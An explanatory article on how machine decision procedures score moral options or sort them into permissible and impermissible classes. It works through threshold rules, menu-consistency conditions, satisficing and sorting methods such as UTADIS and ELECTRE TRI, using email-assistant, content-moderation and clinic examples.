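# Moral scores and permissibility classes in machine decision procedures

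## What is the difference between scoring options and sorting them?

A machine that acts among people often has to choose between actions, some of which are morally better than others. Designers have two basic ways to make it take this into account. They can score the actions, giving each a number for its overall moral quality, and have the machine take the one with the highest number. Or they can sort the actions into permitted and forbidden ones, and let speed, cost or the user's wishes decide among those permitted. Many procedures do both, in either order. The subject belongs to machine ethics, which tries to give artificial agents explicit moral reasoning. Much of its vocabulary comes from moral philosophy and from multi-criteria decision analysis, a branch of operations research that helps people decide when several things matter at once.

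For example, an email assistant might have to answer a party invitation that its user wants to decline because he finds the host's parties dull. The assistant could invent an illness, decline without a reason, give the true reason, or leave the message unanswered. Each of these is an *option*, and the four together are the *menu*. If its designers care morally about honesty and sparing the host's feelings, each of those two considerations is a *criterion*. The designers could mark every option on both criteria, say from 0 to 10, and add the marks. The sum would be a *composite score*, a single number for an option computed from its values on several criteria.

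| Option | Honesty | Feelings spared | Composite score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invent an illness | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Decline without a reason | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Give the true reason | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Leave the message unanswered | 5 | 1 | 6 |

An assistant that chooses the option with the highest score invents the illness. An assistant with a rule against false statements instead sorts the options into two *permissibility classes*, permissible and impermissible. Inventing the illness is impermissible, and the other three options make up the *permissible set*. The rule does not rank those three.

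### Relative and absolute evaluation

Decision analysts describe the contrast in this example as one between relative and absolute evaluation. Bana e Costa (1996), in *Les problématiques de l’aide à la décision*, observes that "better" and "worse" are relative notions, while "good" and "bad" are absolute. An analyst finds out whether one option is better than another by comparing the two, but finds out whether an option is good by comparing it with a norm that is independent of the available options. Roy (1996), in *Problematics as Guides in Decision Aiding*, included the second kind of comparison in his definition of sorting, in which norms define the categories before the analyst assigns any option to them.

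Bouyssou and Marchant (2005), in *An axiomatic approach to noncompensatory sorting methods in MCDM, I*, take up Roy's sorting problem and give the main reason it matters, which is that the best options available may still not be desirable. Bana e Costa encountered this problem when he advised on filling a computing post. The decision-maker did not want to accept a bad candidate, even if that meant rejecting every applicant. Ranking the applicants could not meet this requirement, because any ranking has somebody at the top. Belahcène, Mousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Criteria Sorting models and methods. Part I*, note that value scores in general have the same limitation, since knowing which options rank highest does not tell a decision-maker whether they are excellent or poor. Their everyday example of sorting is the pass mark, which a whole class of students can reach or miss.

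Colorni and Tsoukiàs (2023), in *What is a decision problem?*, state the distinction formally. Let A be the set of options and N a set of external norms. A relative comparison holds between options, so it is a relation on A × A. An absolute comparison holds between options and norms, in either direction, so it is a relation on (A × N) ∪ (N × A). Both kinds can divide A into classes. Even picking the single best option divides A, on their account, into the chosen option and the rest. Whether a procedure is absolute therefore depends on what it compares the options with, not on whether it outputs classes.

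In an absolute evaluation, each option is checked against the norm separately, so adding or removing other options doesn't change the verdict on it, and even a single option can be evaluated meaningfully. In a relative evaluation, an option's standing depends on the other options available. If the invented illness is removed from the assistant's options, declining without a reason moves from second place to first, but it remains permissible under the rule against false statements.

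Numerical scores can be used in either a relative or an absolute evaluation. The 12 points for the invented illness don't depend on the other three options, and the evaluation becomes relative only when the assistant looks for the maximum. If a designer instead compared the same 12 points with a fixed cut-off, the evaluation would be absolute. UTADIS, which Belahcène and colleagues identify as the first multi-criteria sorting method, works this way. It adds up a value for each criterion, u(x) = u₁(x₁) + … + uₙ(xₙ), and puts the option x into category h when u(x) is at least the threshold λₕ and below the next threshold, λₕ₊₁. A rule that turns scores into classes by comparing them with a cut-off is called a *threshold rule*.

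### Three stages and a photograph

*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) divides a moral decision into three stages, with scoring in the first and sorting in the second. In *moral evaluation*, the machine identifies the morally relevant factors of each option and gives it a status that allows comparison, which may be a number or something looser, such as a place in a partial ranking. In *moral assessment*, it compares each status with a standard to determine which options are permissible, so a high score alone does not make an option permissible. In *moral decision*, it selects a permissible option and carries it out. At this stage it may consider efficiency or a user's morally insignificant preferences, provided they do not override the moral constraints.

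Baum and Slavkovik's running example is a content-moderation system that must handle a post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph. Nick Ut took it for the Associated Press in 1972, and it became one of the defining images of the Vietnam War, according to DW's *Facebook reverses 'napalm girl' decision* (2016). The system can either censor the post or leave it up, and the context is a news article about the dangers of chemical weapons. Baum and Slavkovik list six facts that the system might consider: the hour of posting, the author's name, and the photograph's depiction of a naked child, depiction of a living person, public-domain status and historical relevance.

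Baum and Slavkovik begin the evaluation by discarding some of these factors. Dropping the hour and the author's name is reasonable. It is less obvious why they also drop the fact that the photograph shows a living person, since they count it among the morally salient considerations when they first describe the case. They then mark each option as favourable (+), unfavourable (−) or neutral (○) on each of the three remaining factors.

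| Option | Naked child | Public domain | Historical document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censor | + | ○ | − |
| Leave up | − | + | + |

Censoring the photograph accords with norms that protect children but suppresses a historical document. Leaving it up serves public access and historical memory but somewhat harms dignity and risks distressing people. Censoring therefore has one favourable mark and leaving the photograph up has two. Which options are permissible depends on the rule applied to these marks at the assessment stage. If the rule requires at least two favourable marks, only leaving the photograph up is permissible. If any negative mark acts as a *veto*, meaning that one sufficiently bad value makes an option impermissible whatever its other values, the permissible set is empty because both options have a negative mark.

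A different evaluation can also make the options tie. Baum and Slavkovik consider letting the most decisive factor set an option's value. If historical relevance is decisive for censoring the post and the child's nakedness is decisive for leaving it up, both options come out negative and tie.

The example's formal list of relevant factors for censoring contains only the naked child, although the table also marks censoring down for the historical document. If a programmer followed the list, censoring would have one favourable mark and no unfavourable ones, so the veto would permit censoring and forbid leaving the photograph up. The cut-off of two would still give the opposite result, because the counts of favourable marks would remain 1 for censoring and 2 for leaving the photograph up. Whether omitting a factor at the first stage changes the outcome therefore depends on the rule used at the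 second.

When no option is permissible, Baum and Slavkovik suggest that the machine might select the least objectionable one, ask a human, or defer action. They rightly treat this choice as part of the machine's moral competence, because deferring is not always neutral. In this case, the photograph is already online and stays up while the system waits.

In 2016 Facebook removed the photograph used in this example and at first defended the removal, saying that it was difficult to allow a photograph of a nude child in one instance and not in others (Khaosod English, *Facebook Backtracks on ‘Napalm Girl’ Censorship*, 2016). It then reversed its decision, saying in a statement quoted by DW that the value of permitting sharing "outweighs the value of protecting the community by removal". Facebook had moved from classifying the photograph to weighing two values against each other, though nothing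 in its statement suggests that it put numbers on them.

### What the numbers can bear

A count of favourable marks measures moral value only if the marks have equal weight, and nothing in the table makes the plus for public domain weigh as much as the plus for historical relevance. Which arithmetic is meaningful for a score depends on its scale. The standard classification, from the psychologist S. S. Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), sorts scales by the changes one can make to the numbers without losing information. An ordinal scale, such as mineral hardness, fixes only an order, so any change that preserves the order is harmless. An interval scale, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, also fixes the relative size of differences, but its zero is conventional. A ratio scale has a true zero as well, so one length or one count can be twice another.

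Suppose the email assistant's marks for feelings spared are only ordinal. The designers may then replace the 10 for the invented illness with a 7, because 7 is still the highest mark in that column. This lowers the composite score of the invented illness from 12 to 9, so declining without a reason now wins with 11. The assistant stops lying, although the order of the options on that criterion is unchanged. Adding marks therefore makes sense only if a step on one criterion has a definite size and the designers know how to weigh it against a step on the other. The rule against false statements needs only a line between true and false. Stevens wrote that averages of ordinal data are in error to the extent that the steps are unequal, but he saw no good purpose in outlawing them, because they often lead to fruitful results. That tolerance is harder to justify for a machine that acts on the top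 score, at least where the leading options are close together.

Threshold rules also depend on where zero is placed. In an earlier variant of the photograph example, Baum and Slavkovik give censoring 3 "moral points" and leaving the photograph up 4, and permit any option with a positive value. Both options pass, and leaving the photograph up is preferable. But if the points are on an interval scale, we can subtract 3.5 from both without changing their order or the difference between them, and censoring then scores −0.5 and fails. The same problem arises with temperatures, since −5 °C and 23 °F are the same temperature but only the Fahrenheit value is above zero. The rule therefore needs a meaningful zero. Bana e Costa proposes a neutral standard, neither good nor bad. An option is good if the person judging prefers it to the standard, and bad if they prefer the standard. Someone has to specify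 what counts as neutral, because comparing the options with one another is not enough to determine it.

### Four procedures

A procedure can score only, sort only, score and then sort, or sort and then score. The table applies these four procedures to the invitation, using the original marks.

| Procedure | How it works | Result for the invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | Compute a composite score for each option and take the highest | The assistant invents an illness |
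| Sort only | Test each option against a norm and choose freely within the permissible set | The assistant may do anything except invent an illness |
| Score then cut off | Compute composite scores, permit the options that reach a threshold (here 10), and choose among those | The assistant may invent an illness, decline without a reason or give the true reason, but may not stay silent |
| Filter then score | Remove impermissible options by a rule, then take the highest score among the rest | The assistant declines without a reason |

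A procedure that only scores options always returns an answer, even when every option is terrible. One that only sorts options by permissibility may find several permissible options or none, so it also needs a way to choose among several and a plan for when there are none.

Baum and Slavkovik's procedure, which counts favourable marks and applies a threshold of two, is an example of "score then cut off". How much this differs from "score only" depends on how the machine chooses among the options that pass. If it takes the highest-scoring one, the two procedures give the same result unless every option fails. If it chooses on other grounds, such as speed, they can differ much more often.

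Filter then score resembles ordinary optimisation under constraints. Colorni and Tsoukiàs describe a client who wants to place facilities in a city of 20 districts, where a facility covers the districts adjacent to it. The client insists that the facilities cover the whole city, and wants as few of them as possible. Coverage only separates acceptable plans from unacceptable ones, and the number of facilities then ranks the acceptable ones. A plan that leaves one district uncovered is rejected, however few facilities it uses. A *filter*, a step that removes impermissible options before any further choice, works the same way for the email assistant. It removes the lie before any points are added, whereas under both procedures that begin with a composite score, the ten points for sparing the host's feelings make up for the lie.

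## How does a threshold turn a score into a verdict?

When one composite score holds all of a machine's moral information about an option, a threshold rule that permits one option should also permit every option that scores higher, and it should treat options with equal scores alike. Lackner and Maly (2020), in *Approval-Based Shortlisting*, impose both conditions on methods for cutting a long list of candidates to a short one, as book prize juries do. They point out that few results remain possible. A menu of m options has 2ᵐ subsets, but once the scores are fixed, at most m + 1 of them can be the permissible set, because the threshold only determines where to cut the ranking.

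In the invitation example, the invented illness scores 12, declining without a reason 11, the true reason 10 and silence 6. A threshold rule can therefore permit nothing, the top option, the top two, the top three or all four. It can't forbid the lie while permitting another option, because the lie scores highest. A designer who wants that result has to change the scores or add a filter.

### Five places for the cut-off

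Let s(x) be the score of option x, and let "best" and "mean" be the highest and average scores in the menu. The table applies five common rules to the invitation, with a fixed cut-off t of 10, a tolerance d of 1 and a fraction k of one half.

| Rule | Permits x when | Permissible set for the invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | s(x) = best | Illness |
| Fixed cut-off | s(x) ≥ t | Illness, no reason, true reason |
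| Tolerance | s(x) ≥ best − d | Illness, no reason |
| Fraction | s(x) ≥ k × best | All four |
| Average | s(x) ≥ mean (here 9.75) | Illness, no reason, true reason |

In Lackner and Maly's setting, a candidate's score is the number of voters who approve of it. Selecting the candidates with the highest score is then ordinary approval voting. Their example of a fixed cut-off is the Baseball Hall of Fame, where the Baseball Writers' Association of America admits players approved by at least 75% of voters. Tolerance and fraction rules belong to a wider family in which the cut-off depends on the best score and lies below it. Lackner and Maly consider this family well suited to shortlisting because it formalises the aim of selecting everything close to the top. They set the average rule aside because they expect it to select about half of the candidates, which is too many for a shortlist.

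The average rule suits a different task. Brandl and Peters (2018), in *An axiomatic characterization of the Borda mean rule*, describe teachers who want to divide a class into beginners and advanced learners so that skill varies as little as possible within each group. If all the teachers agree on the best student, a rule that takes the maximum puts only that student in the advanced group. The beginners then differ almost as much as the whole class did. Splitting the class at the average avoids this.

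Brandl and Peters study this split for Borda scores, in which an option gains a point each time a voter ranks it above another option and loses one each time a voter ranks it below. In their example with three voters and five options, *a* scores 12, *b* scores 6 and the other three score −6 each. The average is 0, so the rule approves both *a* and *b*, although every voter prefers *a* to *b*. This is reasonable for separating a stronger group from a weaker one, but it is a poor basis for moral permission, because the rule would approve at least one of four atrocities unless they were all equally bad.

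### What each rule needs from the scale

Picking the option with the highest score depends only on the order of the scores. If the designers replace the 12 for the invented illness with 100, or square every score, the same option still comes first.

A fixed cut-off also works with scores that only rank the options, provided that the designers know what the cut-off stands for. Suppose they chose 10 because a truthful but tactless refusal scores 10 and is the least they would accept. If they later square all the scores, the refusal and the cut-off both move to 100, and every verdict stays the same. But if they chose 10 because it looked like a reasonable pass mark, they can't tell where the new cut-off belongs. The rule therefore needs a benchmark that keeps its meaning when the scale changes, such as Bana e Costa's neutral standard. People may dispute the benchmark even when they agree on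 the scores. Baum and Slavkovik treat this as a separate kind of moral uncertainty, and suggest that a machine could aggregate over several plausible ways of turning values into permissions.

A tolerance is in the same unit as the scores, so if the designers double all the scores, they must double the tolerance too. Adding 5 to every score changes nothing, because the gaps stay the same. But if they square the scores, the one-point gap between 12 and 11 becomes 23, while the one-point gap between 11 and 10 becomes 21, so no single number can replace the old tolerance of 1. The rule therefore cannot use merely ordinal scores, which rank the options but don't measure the gaps between them.

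A threshold set at a fraction of the best score needs a scale with a true zero. In the table, silence passes because its 6 points are exactly half of the best score, 12. If the designers subtract 2 from every score, silence has 4 points, half of the best score is 5, and silence fails. Even with a true zero, the rule breaks down when every option is harmful enough to score below zero. If the best score is −10, the threshold is −5, and even the best option fails.

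Using the average score as the threshold requires that differences between scores be meaningful, but the unit and zero point can be arbitrary. With scores of 10, 6 and 0, the mean is about 5.3, so 6 passes. If the scores are only ordinal, the designers can replace the 10 with a 20, which raises the mean to about 8.7, and 6 fails. Multiplying all scores by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change any verdict, because the mean changes in the same way. The usual versions of the Borda score therefore give the same verdicts when voters submit strict rankings, since Brandl and Peters show that the versions then differ only by a change of this kind.

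### Consistency across menus

A machine rarely faces the same set of options twice, so it matters whether its verdicts stay consistent when options are added or removed. The economist Amartya Sen formulated two properties that serve as tests. *Alpha* requires that a permissible option stay permissible when other options are removed. *Beta* requires that if two options are both permissible, the rule must either permit both or forbid both when new options are added.

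Let A be a menu contained in a larger menu B, and let P(A) and P(B) be their permissible sets. Tyson (2005), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, writes alpha as P(B) ∩ A ⊆ P(A). *The Satisfiability Problem for Boolean Set Theory with a Choice Correspondence* (2017) states beta as the condition that if P(A) and P(B) share a member, then P(A) ⊆ P(B).

The average rule violates alpha. When three options score 10, 6 and 0, it permits the one scoring 6. If the option scoring 0 is removed, the mean rises to 8 and the rule forbids the option scoring 6, although nothing about that option has changed. The same happens in the email assistant's case if the invitation comes with a form that requires an answer. Silence is then no longer available, so the mean rises from 9.75 to 11 and giving the true reason becomes impermissible.

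The tolerance rule violates beta. With a tolerance of 3, it permits both options when they score 10 and 8. Adding an option that scores 12 raises the cut-off from 7 to 9, which excludes the option that scores 8 but not the one that scores 10.

| Rule | Effect on the cut-off when options disappear | Alpha | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Falls or stays | Holds | Holds |
| Fixed cut-off | Stays | Holds | Holds |
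| Tolerance | Falls or stays | Holds | Fails |
| Fraction | Falls or stays | Holds | Fails |
| Average | Can rise | Fails | Fails |

The second column explains the results for alpha, since an option that passed can fail in a smaller menu only if the cut-off rises. The average rule also fails beta. It permits 10 and 6 in the menu of 10, 6 and 0, but adding 12 raises the mean to 7, so 10 still passes and 6 no longer does.

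Violations of alpha are the more serious fault in a moral filter, because anyone who can add to the menu can make a poor option permissible by adding a worse one. The verdict also depends on how many times the filter runs. Applied to scores of 10, 6 and 0, the average rule leaves 10 and 6, and a second pass leaves only 10. Nanson's rule, a voting method from 1882, is designed to use this effect. As Brandl and Peters describe it, the rule repeatedly eliminates the options with below-average Borda scores until it finds a winner. In a machine, two modules that both apply the average filter would produce a stricter result than one, probably without anyone intending it.

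Tyson's explanation for why people might violate alpha is that larger menus are harder to survey, so people overlook preferences that they notice in smaller ones. In his example, a person faces options worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 and finds the last three acceptable. When the option worth 0 is removed, the person accepts only the option worth 3. This explanation doesn't apply to a machine that has already computed an exact score for every option.

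A better defence of the average rule is that the menu itself can carry information, but this doesn't explain why the rule fails the tests above, which keep the scores fixed. In Sen's example "Tea or heroin?", which Tyson mentions, someone who would happily accept tea from an acquaintance may prefer to go home if the acquaintance also offers heroin. The offer changes what the guest knows about the host, so it should change the score for staying to tea.

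Beta is easier to give up. A designer may want the standard to rise when a much better option becomes available, and 8 will then drop out before 10 does. Without beta, however, the designer can no longer describe the permissible options as those that tie for first place in a fixed ranking. Tyson proves that a rule which always permits at least one option can be described by such a ranking exactly when it satisfies alpha and a slightly stronger version of beta. No fixed ranking fits the tolerance rule, because 10 and 8 would have to tie when they are the only options, and 10 would have to rank above 8 when 12 is added.

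### Simon's aspiration level

The fixed cut-off became prominent in decision theory as an account of how people choose. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), by the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon, argued that people facing complex decisions have neither the information nor the computing capacity to find the best option. Simon proposed that they look for a satisfactory one, a procedure now called *satisficing*. His example is a man selling his house who regards $15,000 as acceptable, anything above that as satisfactory and anything below it as unsatisfactory. Simon wrote that psychologists would place this boundary at the seller's *aspiration level*, the result he hopes to reach, while economists would place it at the price that leaves him indifferent between selling and keeping the house. The economists' version provides the kind of benchmark a fixed cut-off needs,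 and the boundary would stay in the same place if prices were converted into another currency. Whether a satisfactory option is morally good enough is a separate dispute.

Simon considered the objection that offers of $16,000 and $25,000 may both be very satisfactory, yet any rational seller would prefer $25,000. One of his replies is that the seller may not have both offers at the same time. If offers arrive one at a time and he must answer each before he sees the next, he needs a rule that can judge an offer by itself. Of the five rules, only the fixed cut-off can do this, because a tolerance or a fraction requires the best score in the menu and an average requires all the scores. An email assistant with a fixed cut-off of 10 points could send the first draft that reaches it, while one with a tolerance of 1 would have to work out the best possible reply first.

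A threshold can greatly shorten a search. Simon estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allows about 10²⁴ legal variations. By looking for a clearly winning line instead of the best one, he could examine fewer than 100 in each of two positions he tried.

In an appendix, Simon showed that the seller can sometimes calculate the best cut-off. On any given day, it equals the amount he can expect to receive if he refuses that day's offers and sets his later cut-offs optimally. If he is certain to sell on the last day, and expects $14,000 then, he should accept anything above $14,000 the day before. He can work backwards in the same way to find the cut-off for every earlier day. But the calculation requires almost complete knowledge of the probabilities of future offers. A seller without that knowledge starts high, watches the offers and adjusts.

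This derivation applies only partly to moral scores. It gives the point at which a machine should stop searching for a better action, based on the effort that searching takes, but it doesn't identify the score below which an action is wrong. If a designer uses one number for both purposes, which actions count as permissible will change whenever searching takes less effort.

### When nothing passes

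A fixed cut-off may be higher than every score in the menu, which leaves the permissible set empty. The other four rules normally avoid this because they calculate the cut-off from the menu's own scores. The best score minus a tolerance, a fraction of a positive best score, and the average cannot exceed the best score. Tyson's definition of satisficing also allows the threshold to vary with the menu but never to exceed the menu's best score.

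There are two exceptions. The fraction rule permits nothing when the best score is negative. The average rule permits nothing when all options tie and the designer requires a score strictly above the average. Lackner and Maly avoid such ties by excluding elections in which all candidates have the same score.

A fixed cut-off can also permit everything, however far apart the scores are. With t at 10, scores of 100 and 10 both pass. Thresholds set at the maximum or average score permit everything only when all scores are equal. Tolerance and fraction rules permit everything when every score is close enough to the best, as 10 and 8 were with a tolerance of 3. Only a fixed cut-off can show that every option on a menu is good or that every option is bad.

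Choice theorists usually avoid this difficulty by requiring that every menu contain at least one choosable option. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) drops this requirement and lets an empty set represent an agent who avoids or delays the choice. Alpha then also implies that an agent who finds an option acceptable in a large menu must not avoid or delay the choice in a smaller menu that still contains that option. A machine with a fixed cut-off meets this condition, since the option passes in both menus.

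Simon proposed two remedies for a person who finds no satisfactory option. The aspiration level may fall until an option meets it, or the person may look for new options. He reported that he gave students and friends a problem that offered either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to compute the probability. They were extremely reluctant to stay within the options he allowed and tried to invent safer ones.

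For a moral threshold, widening the search is the better remedy to try first because it leaves the standard unchanged. The email assistant might find a reply that declines truthfully and warmly. Lowering the standard has a particular danger in Simon's version, where each aspiration level depends on earlier successes and failures. After a series of decisions with only bad options, a machine would start the next decision with a lower standard, even if a good option were available.

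If no option passes, the machine needs a fallback. Suppose the designers of the email assistant set the cut-off at 13, so that all four replies fail. Baum and Slavkovik's three suggestions lead to three different results. Taking the least objectionable option means inventing the illness, which has 12 points. Seeking outside input means asking the user. If deferring action means doing nothing, the message goes unanswered, which is the worst option, with 6 points.

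Taking the least bad option when none reaches the cut-off has the tidiest formal properties. The full rule then permits every option that scores at least t or, if there are none, whichever scores highest. This is equivalent to maximizing min(s(x), t). The rule satisfies alpha and beta, always returns an answer, and requires only a ranking of the options and a cut-off on the same scale. The drawback is that the machine will act even when its best option is terrible. Designers could limit this by adding a second, lower cut-off below which the machine must ask before acting.

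A fallback can also ignore the scores. In *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved* (2024), a decision-maker considers options in some order, takes the first that reaches her threshold, and takes the last one if none does. This makes sense for a house seller who cannot return to offers he has refused. But the assistant can still choose any of its four replies, and the rule would make it lie or stay silent depending on which reply it examined last.

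Asking a person helps most when that person can do something the machine cannot. The user might write a fifth reply, or explain that the host is an old friend who won't mind bluntness, in which case the original scores were wrong. If he can only pick from the same four replies, asking him shifts responsibility to him without improving the options. Asking also delays the reply to the invitation.

Inaction is a sound default for machines that can stop safely, such as a robot arm that holds nothing and blocks nobody. In many other cases, doing nothing is already one of the scored options. Silence, for instance, failed the original cut-off of 10. A designer who makes inaction the fallback exempts it from the test that every other option has to pass, and should have a reason, for example that the machine's scores for active options are much less reliable than its score for waiting.

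## How does the way criteria are combined change which options survive?

A threshold acts on scores already computed, and how the designers combine criteria into those scores can matter more than where they set the threshold. Suppose a clinic's software must tell a patient about a worrying test result. It can (A) calm her with a half-truth that gets her to start treatment at once, (B) report the main finding and leave the details to her doctor, (C) say almost nothing and refer her to the doctor, or (D) send the full results immediately. The designers rate each option from 0 to 10 on three criteria.

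| Option | Harm avoided | Honesty | Benefit | Sum | Lowest value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 10 | 21 | 2 | 180 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 | 216 |
| C | 10 | 5 | 1 | 16 | 1 | 50 |
| D | 4 | 8 | 7 | 19 | 4 | 224 |

Each option is best under some familiar method of combining the criteria. A has the highest sum, B the highest minimum and D the highest product. C is best if the designers give harm avoided *lexical priority*, which means that a lower-ranked criterion counts only when all higher-ranked ones are tied.

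The methods differ in the trade-offs they allow. A sum is *compensatory*, meaning that a good value on one criterion can make up for a bad value on another. One point of benefit always makes up for one point of honesty, so A's 10 for benefit makes up for most of the damage from its 2 for honesty. A product is also compensatory, but it depends on proportional changes. Moving from B to D cuts harm avoided by a third and raises honesty by a third and benefit by a sixth, which multiplies the product by 2/3 × 4/3 × 7/6 ≈ 1.04, so D narrowly beats B. A low value reduces a product sharply, and nothing can make up for a zero. The minimum depends only on the worst value, so B would beat an option worth (5, 10, 10). Under lexical priority, C beats A because it leads by one point on harm avoided, despite A's nine-point lead on benefit. Lexical priority is harder to defend when the outcomes are uncertain.

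The winners also depend on how the three criteria are scaled relative to each other. If the designers double the harm-avoided values by scoring them out of 20, D has the highest minimum. If they double the honesty values instead, D has the highest sum. Doubling a criterion's values never changes the winner under the product, but adding a constant to them can. If the designers add 5 to every honesty value, A has the highest product. Lexical priority uses only the order of the values within each criterion.

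The designers can also sort the options. The next table applies four rules.

| The rule permits an option when | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its sum is at least 18 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Every value is at least 5 | No | Yes | No | No |
| At least two values are 5 or more | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| At least two values are 5 or more and none is below 3 | No | Yes | No | Yes |

B passes all four tests, although it ranks only third by sum. A has the highest sum, but the veto in the last row removes it. If the software filters with that veto and then picks the remaining option with the highest sum, it sends D. Using the second rule as the filter instead, it sends B.

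### An option that no weights can select

Designers who don't want A to win will probably adjust the weights. A weighted sum multiplies each value by a non-negative weight before adding, so honesty, for example, can count three times as much as benefit. Equal weights select A, putting all the weight on harm avoided selects C, and putting it all on honesty selects D. No choice of weights selects B, even though no other option *dominates* it, meaning that none is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one.

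A mixture of 20% A, 25% C and 55% D shows why. Its average for harm avoided is 0.2 × 9 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.55 × 4 = 6.5, and its averages for honesty and benefit are 6.05 and 6.1. These are all higher than B's 6, so the mixture has a higher weighted sum than B whatever the weights, unless they are all zero. The mixture's weighted sum is an average of the weighted sums of A, C and D. An average can't exceed all of its parts, so at least one of the three must also have a higher weighted sum than B.

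Adding a cut-off to the weighted sum doesn't help, because whenever B passes, the option that scores higher than B passes too. The rule "every value at least 5" permits B alone, but no weighted sum can. Collecting more data to estimate the weights won't solve the problem, because no weights permit B alone.

Whether this is a defect depends on what the designers care about. A designer who thinks each patient is owed a decent minimum on each criterion has a good reason to want B, but no set of weights would make the software choose it. Someone who looks only at averages over many decisions might say that B should lose, because sending A to 20 patients, C to 25 and D to 55 gives a higher average on all three criteria than sending B to all 100. But 20 of those patients would get a half-truth and 25 would get almost no benefit. The software would not achieve those averages anyway, since with equal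 weights it would send the half-truth to everyone.

### Additive sorting

Additive methods can avoid this blind spot by transforming the values before adding them. UTADIS converts each value xᵢ into a contribution uᵢ(xᵢ), then adds the contributions to get the score u(x). The contribution must never fall as the value rises, but it doesn't have to be linear.

Suppose each criterion contributes its value up to 5, and points above 5 add nothing. A scores 5 + 2 + 5 = 12, B scores 15, C scores 11 and D scores 14. With a cut-off of 15, only B passes. Because 15 is the highest possible score, this cut-off passes the same options as "every value at least 5" on any menu. With a cut-off of 14, D also passes, because the rule allows a total shortfall of one point. An additive rule can therefore be more or less compensatory, depending on the shape of its value functions. Where they flatten out, extra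 points on one criterion no longer offset a shortfall on another.

Designers seldom know these functions in advance. Belahcène and colleagues advise against asking people directly for weights and would rather ask them to classify example options. UTADIS turns such verdicts into a linear program, an optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Each example x gets an error σ(x), which is zero or positive. With a cut-off λ and a small positive number ε, the conditions are

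- u(x) ≥ λ − σ(x) for each example that the person permits, and
- u(x) ≤ λ − ε + σ(x) for each example that the person forbids.

The program chooses the value functions and the cut-off that minimize the total error. To keep the problem linear, it can divide each scale into intervals and make the value function a straight line within each one. If a person permits B and forbids the other three options, value functions that are straight over the whole scale always leave some error, because of the mixture described earlier. Splitting each scale at 5 removes this error.

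However, a few examples are rarely enough to determine the functions. Suppose the person permits B and D and forbids A and C. The capped values with a cut-off of 14 fit these verdicts, but so does a rule that requires only an honesty score of at least 6. The honesty rule would permit a new option worth (2, 9, 9), while the capped values would give it 12 points and forbid it.

One response is to choose a model from the middle of the range that fits. Belahcène and colleagues describe experiments by Doumpos and others in which the leading methods for doing this differed in accuracy by only about 1 to 2%. But the experimenters generated their test verdicts from additive models, so the results don't show whether people's moral verdicts are additive.

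The other response is to keep every model that fits the examples. A verdict is *necessary* if all of these models produce it and *possible* if at least one does. An option scoring (7, 7, 7) is necessarily permissible because it is better than B on every criterion. An option scoring (2, 9, 9) is only possibly permissible. This approach seems safer for a moral filter, since it identifies the cases that the examples don't settle, and the machine can refer those to a person.

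### Sorting against a profile

ELECTRE TRI, the other landmark sorting method according to Belahcène and colleagues, compares each option with a *profile*, a list of borderline values that marks the lower limit of a class. Its simplest form adds the weights of the criteria on which the option reaches the borderline value, and never adds values from different criteria.

In this example, the profile is 5 on every criterion, each criterion has a weight of 1/3, and the required majority is 2/3. The method first adds the weights of the criteria on which an option is at least as good as the profile. B's total is 1. A, C and D each fall below the profile on one criterion, so their totals are 2/3 and all four options reach the majority. The method then vetoes any option that is far worse than the profile on any criterion, which here means worse by more than two points. A is three points short on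 honesty and C is four points short on benefit, so only B and D survive, as in the last row of the table of sorting rules.

The weights in ELECTRE TRI work like votes. An option that scores at least 5 on honesty gets the full weight of that criterion, and a score of 9 adds nothing more. In a weighted sum, the weight of honesty instead determines how many points of benefit make up for the loss of one point of honesty.

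Belahcène and colleagues point out that some schools and universities use rules of this kind. For example, a student passes the year if she scores at least 10 out of 20 in every subject, except that up to two marks may be as low as 8. A student with a 7 in history fails even if she has a 20 in mathematics.

When an option passes both tests, decision analysts say that it *outranks* the profile. The pessimistic version of the method, used so far, permits only options that outrank the profile. An optimistic version forbids an option only if the profile outranks it and the option does not outrank the profile. With the same numbers, the optimistic version permits all four options. The profile is at least as good as C on honesty and benefit, which is enough for a majority. But C's 10 for harm avoided is so far above the profile's 5 that the profile does not outrank C, just as C's low benefit prevents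 C from outranking the profile.

A and C neither clearly meet the standard nor clearly fall below it, so the choice between the versions decides whether permitting them or forbidding them requires proof. The pessimistic version is the better default where wrongly permitting an option would do serious damage.

The original method also makes both tests gradual. In an example from *A theoretical look at Electre Tri-nB and related sorting models* (Bouyssou, Marchant and Pirlot, 2021), an option gets full credit on a criterion if it falls short of the profile by at most one point, none if it falls short by two or more, and partial credit in between. The veto's strength rises from zero at two points short to full at four, and the veto takes effect only when its strength exceeds the total credit. The option needs a final value of at least 0.6.

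With these settings and the profile of 5, A passes. Its honesty is three points short, which gives the veto a strength of 0.5, less than A's total credit of 2/3. C is four points short on benefit and still fails. If A's honesty fell to 1.5, the veto's strength would rise to 0.75. The method would then multiply A's credit by (1 − 0.75)/(1 − 2/3), reducing it to 0.5, and A would fail. For an option with full credit on the other two criteria, the cutoff for honesty is 1.6. This cutoff results from the interaction of four other settings and is not chosen directly, so designers who want a firm prohibition should calculate it.

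### Bouyssou and Marchant's axioms

Bouyssou and Marchant characterise a general version of ELECTRE TRI through conditions on verdicts alone, which lets a designer identify the kind of rule behind a person's verdicts without first guessing its weights and cut-offs. In their noncompensatory sorting model, each criterion has a set of satisfactory values, and an option is permissible if the criteria on which it is satisfactory form a sufficient group. A sufficient group must remain sufficient when a criterion is added. The rule that requires two values of at least 5 fits this model, with any two criteria forming a sufficient group.

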